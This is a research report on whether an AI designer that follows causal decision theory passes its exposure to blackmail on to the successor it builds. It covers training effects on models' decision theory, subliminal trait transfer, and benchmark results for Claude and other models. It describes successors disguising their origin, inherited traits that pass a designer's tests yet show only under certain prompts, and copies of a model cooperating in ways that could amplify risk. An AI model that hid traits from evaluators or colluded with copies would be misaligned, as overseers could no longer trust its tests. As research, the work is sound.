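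They therefore agreed that exposure matters little to an agent that meets no capable threateners. The restriction on what the agent thinks about may also help, because a threat from a distant or improbable adversary can't move an agent that never considers it. But a decisive advantage protects the AI only after the AI has gained it. In retro blackmail, a human researcher with a stolen copy of some code makes the threat, and he could do so while the AI was still gaining its advantage.

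### What the threatener has to know

Linda Linsefors pointed out that Yudkowsky was assuming the LDT agent knew the successor's history. She said the successor could hide its origin, either by convincing the LDT agent that it had always been LDT-like or by leaving the agent unsure. With the right modifications, the successor would then not be exploitable, she said.

The successor doesn't have to hide its origin completely. Suppose an LDT Responder thinks there is a probability h that a CDT agent designed the Proposer it faces. If so, the Proposer will offer whatever the Responder demands. Otherwise, it will offer $5 and no more. Demanding $9.99 earns the Responder h × $9.99 on average, while accepting $5 earns it $5 from either type, so the demand is worthwhile only if h is above about one half. In the stock-market case, the researcher makes his threat only if he is more than 60% sure that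 the successor will pay, so moderate doubt would stop him.

A CDT designer has good reason to create this doubt, because hiding the successor's origin influences what a threatener will know when he decides.

Looking like everyone else can do more than prevent threats. Imagine a large population of LDT agents who play Prisoner's Dilemmas with their neighbors and can't tell one another apart. They cooperate because nearly all their partners reason as they do. A child named Bob is born with a mutation that makes him follow CDT, so he always defects. With the payoffs used earlier, he gets 3 from every game, while his neighbors get 2 when they play each other.

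The disguise may be hard to keep up, though. A threatener with the designer's code can predict that the designer will try to hide its successor, and agents with nothing to hide have a reason to prove their origin. Suppose there are 100 similar agents, and 30 of them are disguised successors that would pay. A researcher who picked one at random would have only a 30% chance of finding a payer, so he would threaten none of them. But if 60 of the other 70 published proof of their origin, 30 of the remaining 40 would be payers, and a 75% chance would be enough for him to make his threat.

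### Ancestry and algorithm

We can test whether the exposure comes from having a CDT ancestor by keeping the ancestor the same and changing the successor's algorithm. Suppose a CDT designer mistakenly builds a full LDT agent, while a blackmailer holds the designer's old code. The successor refuses to pay, despite its ancestry. If the blackmailer could foresee the mistake, he makes no threat and the successor loses nothing. If he couldn't, he makes the threat, then releases the virus when the successor refuses, and both sides lose $150 million. This loss comes from his wrong forecast, and he could make the same error about an agent with no CDT ancestor.

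Son-of-CDT's algorithm is exposed even when the agent running it has no CDT designer. Suppose a programmer who rejects CDT copies the code into a new agent, including the exception for earlier forecasts. If a blackmailer has read her notes and foreseen what she will write, he can threaten her agent and it will pay.

*Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*, a story based on an email by Jessica Taylor, shows the same separation within a family. Pairs of agents each name a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each agent receives the number it named. Otherwise, both receive nothing. Agents with higher payoffs leave more descendants. The population starts out as causal reasoners, who name 5 when they play each other. Then "9-bots" arrive, which always name 9. A causal reasoner who meets one names 1, since that is the most she can get.

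The 9-bots spread until causal reasoners make up only a fifth of the population. At that point both types do equally well:

Causal reasoner: 1/5 × 5 + 4/5 × 1 = 1.8

9-bot: 1/5 × 9 + 4/5 × 0 = 1.8

A causal reasoner named Funk-tunul then starts announcing to other causal reasoners that she will name 9, and they respond by naming 1. She still names 1 when she meets a 9-bot, so her average payoff is 1/5 × 9 + 4/5 × 1 = 2.6. Her descendants name 5 with one another and 9 with causal reasoners not descended from her.

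Funk-tunul's descendants and their cousins all have causal reasoners as ancestors, but the descendants do well while the cousins do badly, because the cousins give in to anyone who demands 9. The story is only an illustration, and it has no designer, since Funk-tunul changes her own behavior and passes it on by reproduction. Some readers also objected, correctly, that a causal reasoner could have thought of announcing 9. Causal reasoners can easily make a commitment that others will see. The cousins do badly because they have no way to resist a commitment that someone else has already made.

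The successor is exposed if it is designed to give in to threats and a threatener can foresee that design. A CDT designer is likely to produce such a design, and its choice is easy to predict. Someone who knows that the designer follows CDT and what it believes about its adversaries can work out which exceptions it would include.

### When the exposure carries over

Retro blackmail and the argument that extends it to separate successors suggest three conditions for a successor to inherit the designer's exposure. These conditions are an inference from cases in the literature, not a published theorem.

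- The threatener acts on information about the designer that the design could not have influenced, usually because he obtained it first.
- He can predict from this information what the successor will do.
- He can damage something that the successor values, and the successor can prevent the damage by giving him what he wants.

If the threatener's information depends enough on the design, a CDT designer will build a successor that refuses him, and the exposure disappears.

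The condition about prediction requires the threatener to have some idea which successor the designer will build. Suppose he knows how a payer and a refuser would each behave, but has no idea which one the designer will build. His decision then has no causal or logical connection with the designer's choice, so even an LDT designer would gain nothing by building a refuser to deter him. The successor might still lose money to him, but we couldn't blame the loss on the designer's use of CDT.

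A threatener has no leverage over a successor that doesn't care about what he threatens to destroy, or over one that can't pay him, for instance because it has no access to the money.

The table applies these conditions to six cases. Where the basis is an inference, the verdict follows from the conditions rather than from a published source.

| Case | Designer's exposure | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
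| The threatener reads only the successor | Shed | The design determines what he finds | Arbital, for Newcomb's problem; inference for threats |
| The threatener reads only the designer and predicts the successor | Inherited | The design can't influence his forecast | Arbital, for Newcomb's problem; Soares and Fallenstein, for blackmail of an agent that modifies itself |
| The threatener reads both | Undetermined | He may or may not change his decision when he sees the successor | Inference |
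| The threatener can't link the successor to the designer | Shed while the link stays hidden | He can't use what he knows about the designer | Linsefors; inference for the limits |
| The threatener addresses only the designer | Undetermined | It depends on what he would damage and who could pay | Inference |
| The successor has different goals | Undetermined | It depends on what the successor values and who chose its goals | Inference |

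### Reading one agent or both

Arbital's account of Newcomb's problem also applies to blackmail. If the stakes are the same as in the stock-market case, the successor loses $100 million to a blackmailer who reads only the designer's code, but nothing to one who reads only the successor's code.

Yudkowsky and Cohen disagree mostly about adversaries who can examine both agents. The researcher in the stock-market case is very averse to risk, so if he examined the successor and saw that it would refuse, he would keep the virus to himself, whatever he had expected from the designer's old code. A CDT designer that knows he will look therefore has good reason to build a successor that refuses. The LDT agent in the ultimatum game may examine the successor just as carefully and still refuse less than $9.99, because it adopted that policy to influence what designers build. In that case, the successor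 inherits the designer's exposure.

Whether the successor escapes the threat therefore depends both on whether the threatener can inspect it and on whether he would drop the threat after finding that it would refuse. A human criminal who wants money and would suffer from carrying out his threat seems likely to drop it. An agent that can bind itself to a policy and deals with many designers is less likely to, since refusing to back down once, even when that harms it, may win it better terms from the other designers.

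### When the threatener can't link the two agents

A successor with a hidden origin escapes any threat that relies on knowledge of its designer, but it may still face other threats. A blackmailer who knows only that most agents of its general kind pay might threaten all of them, and no successor design would deter him. A CDT designer would therefore build a successor that pays, which would lose $100 million each time he made his threat. The successor shares this exposure with the whole group and has not inherited it from its designer.

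The protection also ends if someone learns which successor the designer built. A blackmailer who copied the designer's code years ago could then use his copy again, and a successor with the usual exception would pay him.

### When the threat is addressed to the designer

Suppose the designer is still running and still follows CDT, and a blackmailer sends his demand to the designer alone. If the designer has access to the money, it will pay. The successor hasn't inherited the designer's exposure, but even a disposition to refuse would not let it protect the money, because the blackmailer can go to the designer. To protect the money, the designer has to give up its access when it hands control to the successor. It would willingly do this before a blackmailer had made his forecast, for the same reason it would pay for a device that made it refuse.

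If only the successor can pay, it makes little difference whether the blackmailer sends the demand to the designer or the successor, because a market crash would harm the goals they share. So if the blackmailer foresaw from the designer's code that the successor would pay, the successor inherits the designer's exposure.

A threat to delete the designer itself gives the blackmailer less leverage. A successor that cares about money, and not about the designer for its own sake, would pay no more to save the designer than it expected the designer to earn in the future. If it expected another $20 million, it would pay up to $20 million. If the designer had finished its work, the successor would pay nothing, and a blackmailer who understood this would have no reason to make the threat.

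### When the successor has different goals

A successor with somewhat different goals may care less about what the threatener can destroy. Suppose it manages its customers' money instead of the designer's, and the crash would cost those customers only $40 million. It would refuse to pay $100 million to prevent the crash, and a threatener who predicted this would have to ask for less than $40 million. But new goals can also give the threatener new leverage, because the customers might pay to protect something that the designer would not.

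Whether the successor sheds the designer's exposure depends partly on who chose its goals. If the designer's human developers chose them for reasons unrelated to threats, and the threatener can foresee their choice, the successor escapes any threat that no longer matters to it. If the threatener can't foresee it, he may assume that the successor shares the designer's goals and make a threat that fails and leaves both sides worse off.

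A CDT designer with a free choice would not change its successor's goals to defeat a threatener who relies on the designer's old code. For example, it would not build Schwarz's vengeful agent, which would rather suffer the damage than pay. It rejects that design for the same reason that the agent in retro blackmail declines the patch.

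## Can a designer that works through training install the commitments it wants?

Training can make a successor more or less inclined to pay blackmailers, but a CDT designer wants a successor that pays a threatener who made his forecast from the designer's old code and refuses one who reads the successor itself. If the designer can't train in that distinction, it has to choose one disposition for both, and its choice depends on how likely it thinks each kind of threat is. Some common training methods also affect how a model reasons about predictors, and they may favor paying.

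### Telling old threats from new ones

Like an agent that rewrites itself, the successor may be unable to tell which code the threatener read, because an old threat and a new one can have exactly the same wording.

Asking a threatener whether he read the designer or the successor wouldn't help. If the successor pays anyone who claims to have read only the designer, a threatener who reads the successor will see this policy, make the same claim and collect $100 million. The successor will then in effect pay every threatener. The exception works only if the successor can check the claim, for example against records of who had access to which version.

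When the wording of a threat does reveal the relevant difference, training can teach a model to respond to that difference. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, studied surrogate goals, which are extra goals that deflect threats away from what an agent's owner cares about. In one of their scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. If the owner's AI agent cared as much about the company burning that money as about the rumors, the company could threaten to burn it instead. The new threat would be just as likely to work, but carrying it out would not harm the owner.

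Oesterheld and colleagues put together 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. They trained GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. After training, its chance of giving in to a threat to burn money closely matched its original chance of giving in to the ordinary threat, and it generally became no more willing to give in to pointless threats. But as a side effect, the model's chance of preventing money from burning when no one had made a threat changed by roughly 9 percentage points.

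So even a weak model can learn a fairly fine distinction between threats from a few dozen scenarios. But these scenarios always described what the threatener would do without describing what he had read, and no threatener read the model itself.

Oesterheld and colleagues got similar results with fewer side effects from a program that doesn't change the model's weights. The program prompts the model, in separate conversations, to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. A designer could adapt this by writing a program that checks where each demand came from, then passes it either to a model that pays or to one that refuses. The designer could write the exception exactly in ordinary code, but the program would still need evidence of what the threatener had read.

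### One disposition for every threat

Suppose the designer can only build a successor that always refuses or one that always pays. The following calculation uses the stakes of the stock-market case as an illustration and is not a result from the literature. Let s be the designer's probability that it faces a threat already fixed by someone's reading of the designer. Let r be its probability that a threatener will read the successor before he decides. Assume he reads it accurately.

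| Successor | Loss from an old threat | Loss from a threatener who reads the successor | Expected loss, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | $150 million | Nothing, since he makes no threat | 150s |
| Always pays | $100 million | $100 million | 100(r + s) |
| Pays old threateners, refuses new ones | $100 million | Nothing | 100s |

The successor with the exception is the best of the three by the designer's reckoning. If the designer can't build it, always refusing is better than always paying when:

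150s < 100(r + s), which simplifies to s < 2r

For example, if r is 10%, the designer should build a refuser as long as it thinks the chance of an old threat is below 20%. At a 5% chance, it expects to lose $7.5 million with a refuser and $15 million with a payer. At a 30% chance, it expects to lose $45 million with a refuser and $40 million with a payer.

A CDT designer treats s as a fact about the world that its design can't change. But an accurate threatener who has read the designer decides based on what he expects it to build, so the designer's estimate can be self-confirming.

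Suppose there is a 30% chance that a blackmailer has read the designer's old code and can predict from it exactly what the designer will build. As before, r is 10%. If the designer thinks old threats are unlikely, it builds a refuser. The blackmailer foresees this and makes no threat, so the designer is right and loses nothing. If the designer instead puts the chance of an old threat at 30%, it builds a payer. The blackmailer, if he exists, foresees this too and makes his threat, so the designer's estimate is exactly right, but it loses $40 million on average.

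Neither designer would learn from experience that it should have chosen differently. CDT gives neither a reason to prefer the better outcome, whereas an LDT designer would build the refuser.

Both choices can be self-confirming even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. If he is wrong one time in ten about what the designer will build, the true chance of an old threat is 3% for a designer that builds a refuser and 27% for one that builds a payer, which are still on opposite sides of the 20% threshold. But if the chance that anyone had read the old code were below 20%, only building a refuser would be self-confirming, because a designer would do better by building a refuser even if it expected a threat from every blackmailer who had read the code.

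A designer may therefore be better off without precise tools. The optimistic designer would add the exception for old threats if it could. The blackmailer would foresee this and threaten the successor whenever he existed, which would cost $30 million on average instead of nothing. But the exception would save the pessimistic designer $10 million compared with a successor that always pays.

A designer with crude tools has a much easier choice in Newcomb's problem than in the blackmail case. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is the better design if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the predictor reads the successor and not the designer, the same threshold as for the policy-maker who promotes a decision theory. In the blackmail case, refusing is better only if threateners who read the successor account for more than a third of the total risk, as with the general patch in retro blackmail.

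Almost any CDT designer that couldn't build in exceptions would train its successor to take one box from every predictor. A predictor who had studied only the designer would foresee this and fill the box. If the successor had an exception for such predictors, she would leave the box empty.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

A designer that has decided its successor should refuse threats still has to train it to do so, and reinforcement learning may work against this. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. All the attempts come from the same weights, so a predictor who has read those weights makes the same forecast for each. The comparison therefore shows only which act earns more with the forecast held fixed, which is the same comparison a CDT agent makes when it chooses.

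*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a result of this kind for algorithms that learn an estimated value for each act. If the reward depends on the agent's overall policy as well as on the act it takes, and these algorithms explore enough, they can settle only on policies characteristic of CDT.

This theorem is about behavior and leaves open whether a language model trained this way would also come to think CDT is correct. An August 2026 experiment, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, tested this on Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6.

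The experimenters wrote 32 short scenarios, each a Prisoner's Dilemma between Kimi and another instance of Kimi reading the same text. In one, two stallholders at a fair sell the same goods, and each must hold the standard price or slash it. If both hold, they each get 1 point, and if both slash, they each get 0. If only one slashes, that one gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The scenarios didn't use words like "prisoner" and "defect", but Kimi reliably recognized the setup. In an early attempt at the stall scenario, Kimi reasoned that an identical copy would choose as it did, so it held its price.

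At each training step, Kimi made 16 attempts at each scenario. The score for an attempt was the average number of points its choice would earn against the choices in the other attempts. Suppose Kimi cooperates 90% of the time. With a large number of attempts, the scores are:

Cooperate: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

Defect: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

The average score is 0.9. At every stage, an attempt that defects scores 1 point more than one that cooperates, so the procedure makes defecting more likely. With these payoffs the average score equals the rate of cooperation, so it falls toward zero as training continues. Training converged after 70 steps.

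The experimenters then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory it thought was correct. It named CDT 3.4 times as often as it had before training, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

They also gave Kimi 130 questions from a benchmark that measures sympathy for EDT and CDT. Its answer moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT on 24 questions, moved the other way on 2, and moved from neither theory to CDT on 1. On balance, about 32% of the answers that had favored only EDT switched to favoring only CDT.

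Of the 24 answers, 21 concerned concrete situations: 3 were about Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, and 3 were about stag hunts, games in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too. The other 3 were abstract, as were both of the answers that moved toward EDT. The evidence that Kimi's abstract views changed therefore comes mainly from the open question. The 7 answers about predictors are more relevant to a designer, because they suggest that training on copies can also affect how a model reasons about forecasts.

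Whether Kimi expressed its new views depended heavily on how the question was worded. Before training, it never said in 20 attempts that cooperating with a twin was irrational, and afterwards it said so 18 times. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, whose users mostly favor cooperating, recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, Kimi never said yes, before or after training. If a successor's disposition to refuse blackmail were this sensitive to wording, a threatener could search for a phrasing that made it pay.

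The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple environment that would produce it with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on such close imitations of the twin dilemma. The pressure toward CDT may be much weaker in more general training with several agents, although there may be far more training of this kind. Developers might also find it easy to reverse the effect with further training. One commenter on the post doubted that the questions reveal a model's real preferences, since its answers may reflect what it expects users want to hear.

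The Kimi experiment also didn't include any threats, so what follows is an inference about how the same kind of training should affect a model that faces a blackmailer who reads its weights. As before, he makes his demand whenever the chance of payment is above 60%. Suppose the model currently pays 70% of the time, so he makes the demand in every attempt. The model loses $100 million when it pays and $150 million when it refuses, for an average loss of $115 million. Paying does better than average, so training makes it more common, even though a model that paid less than 60% of the time would receive no demands.

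A model that already refuses would receive no demands, so training would have no refusals to reinforce. But if the blackmailer sometimes made a demand by mistake, training on each one would push the model a little toward paying. A CDT designer that wanted its successor to refuse every blackmailer who reads it could end up with one that pays them.

The result would be different if the blackmailer looked at what the model had done earlier in the same attempt. Refusing once would then prevent later demands, and the model could finish with more money in attempts where it refused.

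A designer could also avoid the problem by comparing whole models instead of attempts by one model. It could train several versions, let the blackmailer read each one, and keep the version that lost the least. Versions that refused would receive no demands and so lose the least. One participant in the discussion of the Kimi post suggested that something similar might happen in Newcomb's problem if training varied the weights slightly between attempts. The predictor's forecast would then vary with the weights, and one-boxing might earn more.

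Participants also disagreed about whether commercial training would produce Son-of-CDT. One thought Son-of-CDT is consistent with everything companies have a commercial reason to want from their AI systems. Another replied that training copies to cooperate would probably push them toward EDT or a form of LDT, since these are the main theories supporting cooperation that a model already knows. The first participant answered that a model could easily learn to consider a decision from its developer's perspective.

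Training that only rewards copies for cooperating can't determine whether the model becomes Son-of-CDT or an LDT agent, because it includes no forecasts made too early for the design to influence. A designer that wanted Son-of-CDT would have to include such forecasts in the training and reward the model for treating them differently from later ones.

### What the overseer scores

The way a designer calculates rewards can matter more than the decision theory its successor follows. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries only to get a high score from an overseer. The overseer bases the score on an estimate of how well things have turned out. The agent uses a decision theory to choose an act, and the overseer uses one to estimate how good the act was. Oesterheld shows that what the overseer observes determines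 which of the two theories governs the agent's behavior.

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and the overseer sees which boxes the agent takes but not how much money it gets. If the overseer uses EDT, she scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. Even a CDT agent will then take one box, because its choice causes the score, although it doesn't cause the contents of the box. If the overseer uses CDT, she scores two-boxing 1,000 points higher than one-boxing, and even an EDT agent will take both boxes.

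If the overseer sees how much money the agent received, her own decision theory no longer matters, because she scores the agent on that amount. The agent then chooses as it would without an overseer.

| | Overseer uses EDT | Overseer uses CDT |
|---|---|---|
| She sees only the choice | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
| She sees the money | Agent's own theory decides | Agent's own theory decides |

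Oesterheld points out that this puts an overseer who believes in CDT in an odd position. Once the agent has acted, she agrees with EDT about how much money it has probably made, since someone who takes one box has probably found it full. But if she scores the agent by that estimate, she will encourage it to take one box. A CDT designer who expects a predictor to read its successor should welcome this.

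Blackmail is harder because EDT and CDT both favor paying once a demand has arrived, so an overseer who used either theory to score the response would reward paying. To encourage refusal, she has to score the response for what it shows about the successor's disposition, or award points for refusing. Oesterheld mentions that an overseer could reward particular acts regardless of their consequences, but he doesn't analyze this case.

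A CDT designer could use such a rule to teach the exception it wants. It could award points for refusing in scenarios where the threatener has read the successor, and for paying in scenarios where he has read only the designer. The designer would have to award the points before it saw how much money the successor had left. If it scored the money instead, the successor's own theory, or whatever theory the training procedure encouraged, would determine the choice. Oesterheld notes that scoring without observing the results makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning.

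Oesterheld's proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already follows either CDT or EDT and already understands its situation. He doesn't model the training process, and he leaves open which theory best describes actual reinforcement learning algorithms. Bell and colleagues partly answer this for algorithms whose rewards depend on what actually happened. Real overseers may look at both the act and its results. In that case, Oesterheld advises aligning the agent's and overseer's decision theories, since either theory could affect the outcome.

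### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

A designer that writes training data may also pass on unintended traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on these numbers. Although the data never mentions cats, the student sometimes becomes more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models.

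*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teacher and student in these experiments had to share a base model (the trained network that developers then train further) or be matched in behavior for the student to acquire the teacher's trait. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theoretical result. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in roughly the direction that the teacher's weights moved when it acquired the trait.

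Later research suggests that sharing a base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary for it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, the student favored that animal more than every control student did in 97% of runs, and in those runs the probability of naming the animal typically rose by about 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of less than 1 point.

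*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger models from different families, Qwen and OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights of one small model.

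The training method also matters. In one increasingly common method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed between different models this way, with no consistent advantage for pairs that came from the same model. A designer using this method could therefore pass on its traits even to a successor with a different base model.

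Suppose a designer that tends to pay blackmailers writes training data for a successor built on the same base model. The data includes some examples of refusing to pay and thousands of examples on unrelated subjects. If the tendency to pay spreads through unrelated data, as a preference for cats does, the unrelated examples could partly cancel the examples of refusing. The successor would then resemble the designer more than intended, and a threatener who had studied the designer could better predict how the successor would respond.

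None of these studies tested a disposition to give in to threats, which may not spread in the same way. Most of the evidence concerns preferences for animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that an experiment with an owl-loving teacher can't show whether the student has acquired the preference or only the concept of an owl. Similarly, a student that thought about blackmail more often wouldn't necessarily give in to it. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a designer might need to worry about its related traits as well as its response to blackmail.

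A designer that tested its successor might miss an inherited trait. Vo and colleagues trained a chain of models on number sequences, starting with a teacher that preferred owls. The last models in the chain still sometimes mentioned owls when they had their usual system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without that prompt, they never mentioned owls, although their internal activity was still shifted toward the teacher's preference. If a tendency to pay behaved the same way, a successor could refuse every simulated blackmailer in the designer's tests and still pay a real one when its instructions were different.

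## Are present AI systems causal decision-makers at all?

The strongest models probably aren't causal decision-makers, judging by their answers to questions about decision theory. They usually favor EDT or LDT over CDT, and more capable models do so more often. But at least one recent model reasons causally when it plays games, and none of the tests involves choosing a successor, which is the decision this report is about.

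### Competence and attitude on DTBench

The main test is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), built by a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomblike problems, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. The 407 questions that test competence have agreed answers. One might ask what CDT would recommend in a given situation. Random guessing would score 40%. The team thinks perfect performance would score at or close to 100%, because a second expert checked every answer.

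The other 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. They have no agreed answers, so Epoch AI leaves them out of the score and separately records how often each model's answers agree with EDT.

The best models answer almost all of the competence questions correctly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, missing about eight. DTBench makes up 20% of their index. Another 20% comes from a test of whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent, and 60% from a test of how well it judges arguments on philosophy and AI risk. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6, and the best achievable score was probably about 91. So models are better at working out what a decision theory recommends than at judging conceptual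 arguments as experts do.

In DTBench, models with higher competence scores also give more EDT answers to the attitude questions. The correlation across all the models compared is 0.8, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. It is 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's.

It is unclear why more capable models favor EDT more. The difference can't be entirely due to stronger models being better at working out which answer fits a leaning that all models share equally. The creators tested this by comparing questions about what each theory recommends in a scenario with questions about what the model would do in it. A model's general competence still predicted its attitude after they allowed for how well it understood the scenario. Participants in an online discussion suggested that developers train on text from LessWrong, or that training several agents together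 favors EDT. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts attitude as well as competence does, so anything that has changed steadily over time could be responsible.

### What Claude models answer

Anthropic found the same pattern when it put the questions to its models for the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, the safety report that accompanied the model. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the card, the results lie almost on a straight line. Anthropic is interested in the subject because models that favor EDT might cooperate with one another without direct contact, which could be useful but could also amplify some risks.

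DTBench can't easily show whether a model favors EDT or LDT, because the two agree on nearly all of its questions. The commentary notes that Opus 4.7 says no when asked outright whether it endorses EDT, and suggests that the trend is toward some other pattern of decisions. DTBench's creators agree that the results fit LDT about as well as EDT. But in their first run, Opus 4.7 disagreed with EDT on 8 questions, and LDT explains only 2 of those disagreements, including the one on evidential blackmail. On the other 6, EDT and LDT give the same answer and Opus 4.7 gave a different one. For instance, Opus 4.7 agreed that Newcomb's problem shows that being rational is sometimes bad for you.

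Emery Cooper, who checked the DTBench questions, later reviewed the results of further runs. On 17 questions, Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and functional decision theory agree on 13 of these and differ on 3, and 1 is unclear. One of the 13 is a disguised version of the smoking lesion, in which Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking. Cooper thinks both theories recommend smoking there, because an EDT agent that already knows its urges learns nothing more from giving in to them.

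Cooper set aside another 16 questions as confounded, meaning that the answer may reflect something other than the model's decision theory. One of them puts an AI system in a position close to a designer's. Alice is programming an AI agent and asks her AI assistant whether it has any concerns about how the program will behave. The assistant notices that training will make the agent act more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether it must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer.

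This question is confounded. A model that rejects CDT might still answer "No" because it doubts that Alice cares about decision theory or because "must" seems too strong, and one that favors CDT might answer "Yes" because Alice asked for any concerns. So the result isn't evidence that Opus 4.7 wants successors to follow CDT, though it raises the possibility that a model could favor EDT and still let a causal successor through without comment.

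Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 provides better evidence of a leaning toward LDT. In 102 cases, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that EDT recommended the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose their shared answer 10 times. Mythos 5 was relying on its own reading of the theory, since no expert has labeled what functional decision theory recommends on each question.

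One of these questions was evidential blackmail. Mythos 5 refused to pay, reasoning that a system that would refuse gets the letter only when there is a scandal, and scandals are rare. It also recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted which answer was probably expected. Anthropic accepts that awareness of being tested may have played some part. A model that remembers the accepted answer to a well-known puzzle might not recognize the same structure in a real threat.

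Anthropic also found that models become more competent and more favorable to EDT when they put more effort into reasoning. DTBench looked for this pattern in the most recent models, but the data were too noisy to support much of a conclusion. If Anthropic is right, a model that quickly writes thousands of training examples might lean less toward EDT than the same model answering one question at length. Anthropic mentions the argument that reinforcement learning could push models toward CDT, as it did with Kimi K2.6, but the trend among its own models has so far been toward EDT.

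### Seven models face Newcomb's problem

In an informal survey in early 2026, a LessWrong user asked seven models for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem. All seven took one box. Four were from American companies (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three were from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). In a 2020 survey of philosophers, the most popular answer was to take both boxes, chosen by about 39%, so the models weren't just repeating the most popular view among philosophers.

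An agent can take one box without being convinced that doing so is right. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing gains $999,000 if EDT is correct and costs $1,000 if CDT is correct. An agent that weighs the theories by these stakes would take one box even if it gave EDT only a 1% chance of being correct.

The survey therefore included a second version, in which the opaque box holds $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing now gains only $1 if EDT is correct but still costs $1,000 if CDT is. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Gemini kept its answer but expressed much less confidence, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer when asked again.

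This version doesn't separate the theories as neatly as it seems to, because the answer depends on how accurate the predictor is. If she is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

An EDT or LDT agent would take both boxes unless the predictor was right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated payoffs of about $990 for taking one box and $1,010 for taking both. DeepSeek took both, as all three theories recommend with these numbers, while Grok still took one. So a model that sticks to one box isn't necessarily following EDT or LDT more faithfully than one that switches.

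All the models that answered a question about the smoking lesion chose to smoke, though Kimi gave its answer with little confidence. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box and smoking, but many defenders of evidential decision theory would give the same two answers.

The method was too loose to support firm conclusions. The author didn't run the questions many times, used personal accounts for two of the models, and had Claude summarize the answers. The models' confidence varied from one attempt to the next. Wording can also matter a great deal. Someone who gave models a separate set of philosophical questions reported that Fable 5 took both boxes by default, but only one when told to ignore what philosophers think.

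### Cooperation between similar models

A game shows what a model itself chooses, rather than which answer it endorses. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with another agent. They told each model how similar it was to the other agent, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and recorded ten choices at each level.

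A CDT agent would defect at every similarity score, while an EDT agent would cooperate once the score was high enough. Suppose the score is the probability that the other agent will make the same choice for the same reasons, and that otherwise it will defect. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 2 × the similarity score and defecting is always worth 1, so an EDT agent cooperates when the score is above 50%.

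| Model | Choices as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defects at 0%, and always cooperates once the score reaches a point between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most often (70% of the time) at a score of 80%, then falls back to never cooperating |
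| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, and cooperates slightly more as the score rises |

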